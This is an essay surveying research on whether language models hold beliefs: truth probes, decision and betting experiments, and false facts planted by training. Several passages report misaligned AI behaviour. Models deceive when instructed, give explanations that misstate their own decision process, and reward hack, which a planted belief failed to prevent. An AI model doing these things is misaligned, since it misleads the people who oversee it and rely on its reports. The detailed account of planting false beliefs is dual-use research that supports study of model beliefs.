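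To pass the test of *use*, a state has to influence what the model writes in the way a belief would. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. The model now recommends the newspaper, which at least gives some cover, so the state passes. The state would fail if the model kept recommending the umbrella whatever they did to the state, even if a probe could read it perfectly.

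Yang and Jia (2025) found in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* that models took back a wrong answer only if their internal activity marked it as wrong, and that altering this activity changed whether they took it back. But the activity often didn't match the models' answers when they were asked the relevant factual questions directly. So a model may be able to give the right answer and still fail to internally mark its own wrong answer as wrong.

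Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effects also depend on what its holder wants. A liar uses her knowledge of where the money is to send the police somewhere else. If we don't know a model's aims, we can't always say how a change in its beliefs should change its output.

### Applying the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They probed the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, and also individual attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. Large models separated true from false with high accuracy, and shifting their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed what they did next, but coherence was only moderate. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on varied data, they found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, with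 especially encouraging results for single attention heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which holds that a belief is, roughly, whatever plays the role of one.

This is the best evidence so far that one kind of state can meet all four criteria reasonably well. The result for use matters most, because a feature that only correlated with truth in the researchers' data would be less likely to change the model's behaviour in the right way. The result for uniformity is harder to interpret. Suppose that true and false statements about cities differ only along a horizontal line in the model's activity, and those about plants only along a vertical one. A probe trained on both subjects could read along the diagonal and classify both correctly, even though the model had no common representation of truth. Ruling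 this out requires testing the probe on subjects that were not in its training data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments in which the truth directions for different tasks were almost at right angles, like the lines for cities and plants. Yet training on several tasks together produced a direction that worked for all of them. The paper proposes that models contain both general and specific truth directions. If so, a model can partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, since each of their criteria comes in degrees.

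### True, false and neither

Most truth probes place every statement on a line from false to true, which leaves no room for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think this is a mistake. They also object to treating the researchers' labels as a record of what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no information about whether it is true.

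They assembled more than 22,000 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". About half the statements were negated. They tested sixteen openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights.

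Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe combines three detectors, one each for true, false and neither. It looks for the tokens that carry the relevant signal instead of reading only the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, the statement isn't true or false until "Latvia". The probe did better than older ones on subjects it had not been trained on. The older probes, including Marks and Tegmark's, often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had adapted them so that they could abstain. Asking the models directly also worked badly, because they tended to favour one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

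The directions for "true" and "false" were almost independent rather than opposite. They scored 1.93 on a measure that would be about 1 if both lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent. This doesn't show that the models are incoherent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, but the amounts of evidence for each don't have to, and a model could track the evidence on each side separately. For example, someone who has never heard of Staakess has almost no evidence that it is in Marbate, or that it isn't, but she can still be sure that one of the two is true.

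Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the model uses the directions that probes find. They cut off sentences such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted the model's activity along the "true" direction, and measured how much this changed the probability of "Latvia" compared with a random alternative of the same length. The comparison controls for the possibility that the shift makes every word more or less likely. The extra effect on the right word was 0.44 standard deviations with their probe's direction, but only 0.16 with Marks and Tegmark's. A direction found by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's method had almost as large an effect, 0.41, even though it was worse at classifying statements.

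This bears on Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting, which applies to models that haven't assessed whether their answers are true. If an internal truth signal helps a model choose "Latvia", then information relevant to the answer constrains what it writes. The experiment used simple sentences with known answers, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens when a model invents a court case.

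The "neither" detector may also be responding to unfamiliar strings of letters, such as "Staakess", rather than to the model's ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are only a stand-in for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A statement that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even would make a better test, since all its words are familiar but nobody knows whether it is true.

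### Can a model contain propositions?

Some philosophers deny that a language model contains anything for a truth probe to find. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues that models invent facts because they can't represent *propositions*, the things we believe, which can be true or false. For Mácha, a proposition in a model would have to be a separate unit that has a truth value and can combine with other units. We would also have to be able to find and change it independently, and training or design would have to link it to the facts. Without such units, he argues, truth can't constrain what a model writes.

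Mácha's main evidence comes from attempts to correct models. Researchers who trained a model to name Windhoek as the capital of Namibia found that it then gave "Moscow" a lower probability as the capital of Russia. He infers that the model doesn't store the fact about Namibia separately, so changing one fact distorts many related ones. He thinks developers should build propositions into the most basic level of a model.

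The experiment shows that facts are entangled in a model's weights. But a truth probe measures the activity that a particular sentence causes, not the weights. The model could have a distinct state for "The capital of Namibia is Windhoek" while it processes that sentence, even if its knowledge of Namibia and Russia is stored in the same weights. Human memories may well be entangled too. No surgeon can change only what a person believes about Namibia, yet we still think the person has beliefs about Namibia. Mácha's requirement that a proposition can be changed independently therefore seems too strong for belief, though it may be a sensible goal for engineers who want to correct mistakes without causing new ones.

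His explanation of invented facts also leaves out a possibility. A model might represent a claim as false, or as one it has no information about, and write it anyway because training rewarded guessing. If so, the way to fix the problem would be to change what training rewards.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that even if models contain states that track truth, we can't tell whether those states are beliefs unless we see how the model behaves in many situations. Their example is *acceptance*, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A cook may doubt that a guest is allergic to nuts but plan the whole meal as if he were. Her acceptance guides what she does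 and fits with the rest of her plans, and what she accepts may even be true. But if offered a bet, she would bet that he wasn't allergic.

The cook's acceptance differs from a belief in that it depends on what is at stake. A belief should stay much the same across situations unless the evidence changes. To tell acceptance from belief in a model, we would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede think a probe trained to sort statements into true and false is too crude for this.

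Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already involves behaviour, because it requires that changing the state changes the output. But a single intervention could produce the same result whether the state was a belief or an acceptance, so Friedman and Duede are right that the criteria don't separate the two. Probes can still be useful, because researchers could vary the stakes, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the same probe's reading changes. In the cases of diagnoses, bets and Werewolf, researchers instead infer beliefs from decisions.

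If a state convincingly passed all four tests, that would refute the claim that a language model makes no internal distinction between true and false, and help us predict what the model will write about untested subjects. Many representationalists would be willing to call the state a belief, although Herrmann and Levinstein say only "belief-like". They deliberately leave out how beliefs should change over time, so a state could pass without responding to new evidence as a belief should. Experiments with planted facts help to test this. Passing also wouldn't show that the model is sincere, because a model can represent a claim as false and still make it. If no state passed, Herrmann and Levinstein think attributing beliefs to the model would be much less helpful, but an interpretationist could still attribute them if the model's behaviour was coherent enough.

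Telling a model to lie is one way to vary the situation without changing the evidence. A person asked to say that Paris is in Spain still believes it is in France. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a 2025 experiment found that when researchers told models to deceive, truth probes tracked the answer the models were instructed to give instead of the true one. The instructions are unlikely to have changed what the models took to be true. More probably, the probes had picked up what a model was about to present as true, which is hard to distinguish from what it takes to be true unless someone asks it to lie.

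## Diagnoses, Werewolf and bets: beliefs inferred from decisions

If your neighbour runs to the station at ten past eight, you can guess that she wants to catch a train and thinks it leaves at quarter past. You can also predict that she will slow down if someone tells her the train is late. You don't need to examine her brain to do either. Interpretationists think that to have beliefs is to be predictable in this way. On the version that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to ChatGPT, a system has a belief if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief, along with certain desires.

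The assumption of rationality matters because many things, such as pendulums, are predictable but have no beliefs. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, we could explain why your neighbour is running by saying that she thinks running delays trains and wants hers to be late. Daniel Dennett's view rules out such explanations by requiring that a believer mostly believe what it should, given its purposes, abilities and information.

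Eric Schwitzgebel's account also bases belief on stable patterns in a system's behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the system is made of, as Freedman and Toni (2026) describe it in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to say so, to walk round the pond and to call her dog back. Unlike interpretationism, this account holds that the pattern itself makes her a believer, whether or not assuming that she is rational is the best way to predict it. The account also allows for borderline cases. A man who says that the ice is safe but won't step on it has only part of the pattern, and there may be no simple answer to whether he believes what he says.

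### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models behave like believers by giving nine of them 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. In the third, a model predicted the results of social science experiments. For example, it might read that one group saw an article about a rising stock market and another saw one about mobile phone networks, then judge whether the first group would say that blue-collar workers were doing better.

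In one game of Werewolf, the model has to judge Jamie from the point of view of Alex, the doctor. Two of the eight players are werewolves. Alex isn't one, and neither was Kai, whom the werewolves have already killed. The two werewolves are therefore among the other six players, so until somebody says something revealing, the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is one in three.

The researchers asked sixteen questions about each case. Three were about likelihood, to be answered with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or a range. One was about a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate Jamie. The other twelve were about decisions on stated terms, in three forms. The researchers might tell a model to vote against Jamie if the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is at least 33.3%, tell it that sparing a werewolf is twice as bad as eliminating an innocent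 player, or offer it a bet that wins two points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one point otherwise.

These come to the same thing for someone who cares only about the average result. If p is the probability that Jamie is a werewolf and the bet wins r points, then accepting is better than declining when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means that

p > 1/(r + 1).

When r is 2, the threshold is one in three. Smolin and Wilder also set r to 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

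They then built a statistical model that gives each case one hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The probabilities that the language model states should scatter around this number. Its decisions should follow a curve, which we can write in terms of odds:

odds of acting = (odds of the event ÷ odds at the threshold)ᵇ

The threshold is the point at which the language model is as likely to act as not, and b measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the hidden number for Jamie is 60%, or odds of 1.5, which is three times the threshold of one in three, or odds of 0.5. If b is 3, the odds that the language model accepts the bet are 27 to 1, so it accepts about 96% of the time. If b is 0.5, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, and it accepts 63% of the time.

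A number with no restrictions could encode any behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder required b to be positive, which means that a higher degree of belief always makes the language model more likely to act. They also assumed that the sixteen answers are independent of one another once the hidden number is fixed, so that number has to account for any correlation between them.

They fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For a new patient, they worked out the hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They were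 only slightly more likely to act when the hidden number was higher, and not reliably so. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made no detectable difference.

Success on new cases is fairly weak evidence of belief if an observer has seen how the model handles the same type of question. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted their statistical model on two forms of decision, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted the third. They also fitted it on two areas and predicted the third, and then changed both the form and the area at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases nearly perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. This is closer to how we predict a neighbour's reaction to a delayed train when we have never seen her in that situation.

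For the best models, a single stated probability gave the researchers over 90% of the predictive success they got from the full set of answers. So asking such a model seems to be quite a good way to find out how likely it takes an event to be, at least for questions like these.

All sixteen prompts told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, so a capable model may have written down an estimate each time and compared it with the threshold it was given. That would partly explain its coherence, but the estimates would still have to agree across separate prompts. The researchers also found that reasoning can change the estimate. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, which makes it harder to say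 whether a belief would belong to the model or to one conversation with it.

Each case had one unknown with two possible answers and one decision, so the experiment can't show that the models would be as coherent over a long task. The researchers kept only the cases where a model gave all sixteen answers in the required format. This excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but none for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, so the exclusions probably don't explain why the strong models did well.

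### Refusing a good bet

Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that Jamie is a werewolf but turns down the bet that wins two points or loses one. By its own figure, the bet is worth

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points

on average, and declining is worth nothing. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't believe what it said. But people also turn down favourable bets, often because they dislike risk. A refusal depends on what someone wants as well as on what she believes, so it can't tell us about either on its own.

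Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction, though such differences between forms of question had largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't hold them directly as probabilities. Similarly, a baker might always know which of two ovens is hotter, and put her bread in that one, but be bad at estimating their temperatures in degrees.

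Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, got much worse results from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probabilities of future events, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave it the market's probability and some money to bet. A model that gives an event a 30% probability should bet against it if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet in the direction its own estimates implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet in the opposite direction.

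The prompt described the market as fair, which gives a model some reason to move its estimate towards the market's. This could explain small bets, but not bets on the wrong side, since a model that starts at 30% would have to go past 50% to have a reason to bet on the event. The bets weren't random, because each model tended to choose the same side when the researchers changed what it was supposed to maximise. An interpretationist could therefore say that these models had stable beliefs and bet according to them, but reported them badly. This explanation would be too convenient, though, unless the beliefs inferred from the bets also predicted something else.

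In another test, Pal and colleagues gave the models a random selection of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then supplied the rest. They compared each model's new probability with the one Bayes' theorem gives from its first estimate and its own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The typical gap (the square root of the average squared difference) was about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least. The extra measurements made the estimates less accurate for every model except GPT-4o.

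The models in this test had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the researchers took the probabilities from the model's predictions for that letter. Smolin and Wilder let their models reason before answering, and most of their models were newer. Both differences probably matter. But Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a task poorly predicted whether it would act on its beliefs, so we shouldn't assume that a model that answers well is also coherent.

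The models were more consistent when a user told them that they were wrong. Someone with beliefs should first give up the answers they are least confident in, and most of the models roughly did so. On a scale from −1 (the exact opposite of consistent) to 1 (perfectly consistent), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But on one set of factual questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, because it was more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

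### Knowing more than it says

Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that bets could reveal a language model's beliefs, since nobody can really pay it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that work without knowing a model's preferences. The first checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but mostly diagnoses it in those who have it. The model must be using something about these patients that it didn't include in the 30%. The second test checks whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose a disease as the probability it states rises.

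Yamin and colleagues tried four models on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities left out, though often very little. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, knowing the true diagnosis as well as the stated probability improved predictions of its decisions by 0.2% for diabetes and 11.5% for crying. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek R1 on fever. In the second test, GPT-5 reasoning at length had no significant failures, while Llama 4 Scout failed half of the comparisons between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out.

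They also checked whether the probabilities agreed with one another. Suppose a model gives a feverish child a 20% chance of a serious infection, but gives 50% if she is lethargic and 10% if she isn't, and puts the chance that she is lethargic at 50%. The last three figures imply a 30% chance of infection, not 20%. All the models made such errors, usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities didn't always make smaller errors. People can likewise act sensibly on their beliefs and still be bad at probability. Wilder worked on both this study and the one with Smolin, so the two studies' broadly similar conclusions are not independent.

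Freedman and Toni compared models' choices with the reasons they gave for them. They asked eight versions of four models to choose, for example, between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients keep taking them. Each drug was better than the other on at least one quality. The researchers used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each quality, and these weights correctly predicted 80.4% of its new choices. But the models' answers about which quality had mattered most to a choice matched the weights only 61% of the time.

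Some of these mismatches were close calls between two qualities, but others seem to have been real mistakes. In 314 cases where the model named a different quality from the one picked out by the weights, deleting the quality it named changed its choice 36% of the time, while deleting the one picked out by the weights changed it 59% of the time. However, when the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never said that the border's thickness mattered most.

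Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", because the models' choices follow a pattern that the models can only partly describe. But the weights may not be beliefs. A heavy weight on safety might express a belief about what keeps patients well for the next five years, or just a preference for safe drugs. The result is more useful as a warning about models' explanations of their own decisions. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models are good at reporting how likely they think something is, but models may still be bad at reporting why they made a decision, as people often are.

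### Can a model be irrational?

All these tests measure models against standards of coherence, such as the rule that the probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to one. A toaster doesn't meet these standards, but we wouldn't call it irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish *irrational* things, which break the rules of rationality, from *arational* things, to which those rules don't apply. They argue that models that have only been pre-trained are arational.

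They grant that a base model may represent the world. But a belief is defective if it is false, and not every representation is like that. For example, you can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, as long as you don't believe it. A base model's internal states serve to predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world wouldn't be defective if it predicted the text better. They conclude that these states aren't beliefs. The model also has no reason to be coherent, because it learns from text written by people who contradict one another. On this view, we have to be coherent because we are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions.

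Hofweber and colleagues argue that training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because truth then becomes part of what the states are for. They think that connecting cameras to a model, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might do the same. Once a model aims at truth, a result the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 gives it a reason to be coherent. Suppose the model is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, its total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If it were 50% confident of each, its error would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so it can get closer to the truth without knowing anything more about the weather. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set with less error, whatever the facts are.

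To measure a model's degree of belief, Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking it whether something is true, adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, and dividing by the total for yes and no. If it would agree 45% of the time, disagree 15% of the time and avoid the question the rest of the time, its degree of belief is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. They point out that this method can't work for a model that lies, because the method takes the model's answers at face value.

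Their view makes incoherent answers harder to interpret. A model may contradict itself because it fails to track the truth, or because pre-training rewarded it for predicting people who contradict one another. They also doubt that rules for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a model that can't perceive anything. Pal and colleagues assume in their diabetes test that a blood glucose reading in a prompt counts as evidence, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't, since doctors also read most of their patients' results.

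Interpretationists can't accept that how a model was trained decides whether it has beliefs. Two models could have exactly the same weights even if one was trained for truthfulness and the other, by an enormous coincidence, got them from predicting text. They would give the same diagnoses and make the same bets, so for an interpretationist either both have beliefs or neither does. Hofweber and colleagues' argument implies that only the first could have them. In practice the disagreement matters less, because the models most people use have had both kinds of training.

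### A good predictor of believers

Doctors are fairly coherent, and so is much of what they write. A program that predicted a doctor's writing very well might therefore recommend the same tests and accept the same bets as a doctor, without believing anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number might then be a good estimate of what a doctor would believe.

But just as a program couldn't predict the coin tosses well without tracking the coin, it can't predict which of 500 patients a good doctor would worry about without some way of telling which patients are at risk. The objection has to be that the program uses this information only to predict the doctor. We could test this in cases where the doctor is wrong. A model writing as an eighteenth-century physician should recommend bleeding the patient. If we then drop the role and offer it a bet on whether bleeding will help, a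 model with its own view should bet against it. Smolin and Wilder's cases didn't separate predicting the doctor from having a view in this way.

A perfect imitator might also pass that test by predicting what a modern doctor would bet. The philosopher Ned Block raised the extreme version of this problem in 1981, when he imagined a machine that finds a stored reply for every possible conversation. If the replies were sensible enough, the machine would behave just like a believer. Some interpretationists may accept that it has beliefs. Those who don't must add a condition about how the behaviour is produced, which is part of what representationalists require.

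We can find out whether a language model resembles Block's machine without settling what to say about that machine. Smolin and Wilder suggest that behavioural tests can tell researchers what to look for inside a model. Researchers could try to find a state that rises and falls with the hidden number from patient to patient, and then shift it. A machine that looks up stored replies would have no such state. If shifting the state moved the model's stated probability, its decision about screening and its bets together, the researchers would have found a common cause of all three, and that state would be doing much of what we expect a belief to do.

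## False facts planted by training: do a model's states answer to evidence as beliefs do?

Even if a single state inside a model guided everything it said and did about a patient, it would be odd to call that state a belief if no evidence could change it. When planning a journey, you can suppose that your train will be late and keep supposing it for the sake of the plan after the train has arrived on time, but you can't keep believing it.

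### What "aims at truth" means

Philosophers often explain this difference by saying that belief aims at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Bernard Williams coined the phrase in his 1973 essay "Deciding to Believe" to describe several features of belief. One is that we assess beliefs, unlike many other states of mind, as true or false. Another is that someone who says "I believe that it's raining" is generally also claiming that it is raining. Williams also argued that nobody can believe something simply by choosing to. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the Thames has run dry, you can imagine that it has or act as if it has, but the money gives you no reason to think it's true.

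Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, calls it a truism that to believe something is to believe that it is true. According to *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout, David Velleman thought this couldn't be what distinguishes belief, because to wish for something is likewise to wish for it to be true. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, say that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true. They distinguish belief by holding that to think of a state as a belief is to think of it as *regulated for truth*, and as correct only if what it represents is true.

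The word "aims" suggests a purpose. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* points out that the aim can be understood as a goal the believer consciously holds, or as a goal at a level below the believer as a whole. A runner's body keeps its temperature steady by sweating, though she doesn't plan to sweat. Similarly, if you open the fridge and see no milk, you stop believing there is milk in it, without first resolving to believe only truths. A system has to be trying to reach the truth only if the aim is a conscious purpose. If the aim is this kind of regulation, a language model could have beliefs without trying to do anything, as long as its states changed with the evidence in the right way.

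Regulation can also fail. A mother may go on believing that her son is innocent long after everyone else in court has stopped, and we don't conclude that she is only imagining it. So one stubborn state can still be a belief if the system's states generally respond to evidence. Not everyone accepts that truth sets a special standard for belief. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) argues that rules about what to believe always come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. His claim is about what believers *ought* to do, so he could still agree that beliefs in fact tend to change with the evidence.

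### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models took them in. To plant the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they had another model write 40,000 invented documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, set in a world where this was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with putting a persuasive case for the fact in the model's prompt and with mechanistic editing, which directly alters the weights that link a subject with a fact.

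The 24 planted false facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted reports of recent events in that data. The rest were technical errors, some subtle (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) and some "egregious" (gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square).

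A model that has taken in the false oven temperature should use it even in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers therefore asked models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models used the false fact in such tasks whether it was planted by training or presented in a persuasive prompt, while mechanistic editing mostly failed to make them do so. A planted false fact about gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

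False facts planted by training held up better under challenge than those given only in a prompt. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. A model trained on documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48% gave that result when asked. The researchers then told it that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, but it still said the amendment had passed. A model that had read the false account only in its prompt returned to the correct answer when challenged. Trained models also mostly kept to their planted facts through four rounds of argument with another model, except for some of the egregious ones.

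The Kansas model's error is understandable, because nobody can work out from first principles how Kansas voted, but a physicist has many ways to see that an inverse cube law of gravity must be wrong. The model with planted gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. So the planted facts were least robust where there was the most reason to reject them. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability the original model gave to a false fact predicted how well planting would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most of their measures.

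More reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. Even with around 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. In one answer it noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, then settled on 450°F anyway.

Finally, they examined the models' internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted facts as true, but they did the same for most facts given in a prompt, which prompted models easily abandoned. For a stricter test, the researchers planted twenty false and twenty true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched for any direction in its activity that separated all the false statements from the true ones. They found a direction that picked out most of the planted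 falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that were picked out, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to traces of that.

### Documents that admit they are false

These tests measure what a planted state does once it is there. To find out whether it answers to evidence, we also need to know what produces it and what can remove it.

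Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them still planted the more plausible false facts about as well as training without the notice, and only the egregious ones were weakened. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, or to nobody, also made little difference.

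A report is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. If a report that cakes bake at 450°F is twice as likely to appear when the claim is true, ten independent reports multiply the odds in the claim's favour by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. But a document written to spread a falsehood, and labelled as one, is no more likely to appear if the claim is true, so even 40,000 of them should not raise the odds. The models learned from such documents anyway, which suggests that training responds to how often and how consistently a claim appears, and to how well it fits what the model has already learned, but hardly at all to whether its source deserves trust.

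The planting did fail when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to *pretend* that a false fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answer. They suggest that this training had affected only the part of the model that plays roles. The difference between the results of the two kinds of training is close to the distinction Shah and Velleman draw between believing something and imagining it.

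Another experiment raised the stakes of answering falsely, which Friedman and Duede recommend as a way to tell belief from acceptance. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true often stopped pretending when a false answer would have caused real harm. Models with planted facts were much more likely to still give the false answer, at least for subtle errors and recent events. If they were only pretending, it is hard to see why they wouldn't have stopped too.

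Planted facts are also less secure than they seem in a debate. When the researchers wrote a scene in which a model used a web search tool and the tool returned a detailed account of the truth, far fewer models kept to the planted fact. But when the tool returned the false account, the original model, which had no planted facts, often accepted it, although it had previously answered correctly. Giving up a planted fact after a search therefore does not by itself show that a model responds properly to evidence. Someone who did would give a search result some weight, but would need much more than one web page to change their mind about something as well established as gravity.

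Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any fact placed between special markers in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document. They tested it on new facts and counted how often its answers followed the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did so in 9% of its answers, compared with 65% after training on a hundred facts and 86% after ten thousand. The trained model was easier to argue out of such a fact than a model trained on that fact alone.

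They also used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These came up often when the original model processed a false fact between the markers, but the trained model processed it much like a true one. At that moment, the state looks like a belief in both the model's behavior and its internal activity. But it appears and disappears with a line in the prompt, whatever the evidence, and in that respect it is more like a supposition. Examining a model at a single moment can't distinguish a belief from a supposition if the difference lies in what would make the state change. Sutradhar and Roger claim only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact.

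They also report that ordinary planting, one fact per model, damages a model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as "orrenite". A person misled about oven temperatures doesn't usually become less sure which minerals exist. A planted view may also fail to have the effects one would expect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find the flaws. The researchers hoped that a model that believed this could later learn to exploit such flaws without starting to misbehave in other ways, but the planted view did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

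### Certain answers that collapse

A model's answers can be poorly tied to evidence even when nobody has planted a false fact. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. For example, it had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the researchers added misleading context, such as a discussion in which other AI agents all named Jacob Palis, the model's accuracy over the whole set fell from 100% to 33.8%.

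They propose that a sturdy belief is one whose neighbours are also in place. A model that knows a good deal about Viana's career should be harder to confuse about his post than one that has only memorised the answer. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by its typical success on *m* related questions:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

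Suppose a model always gets Viana's post right, and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 25% of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.125, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.59. The model would have got a perfect score if the test had repeated the main question instead of asking related ones.

Xu and colleagues calculated this score for facts in science, the arts, social science and sport, with about eight related questions per fact. Among the facts that a model had answered perfectly, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. After a single piece of misleading social context, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group. For a version trained to reason, the corresponding falls were 11.3% and 22.6%. Larger models in one family showed much the same gap as smaller ones. Asking a model to reconsider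 its answer generally helped, while asking it to reason first sometimes made things worse.

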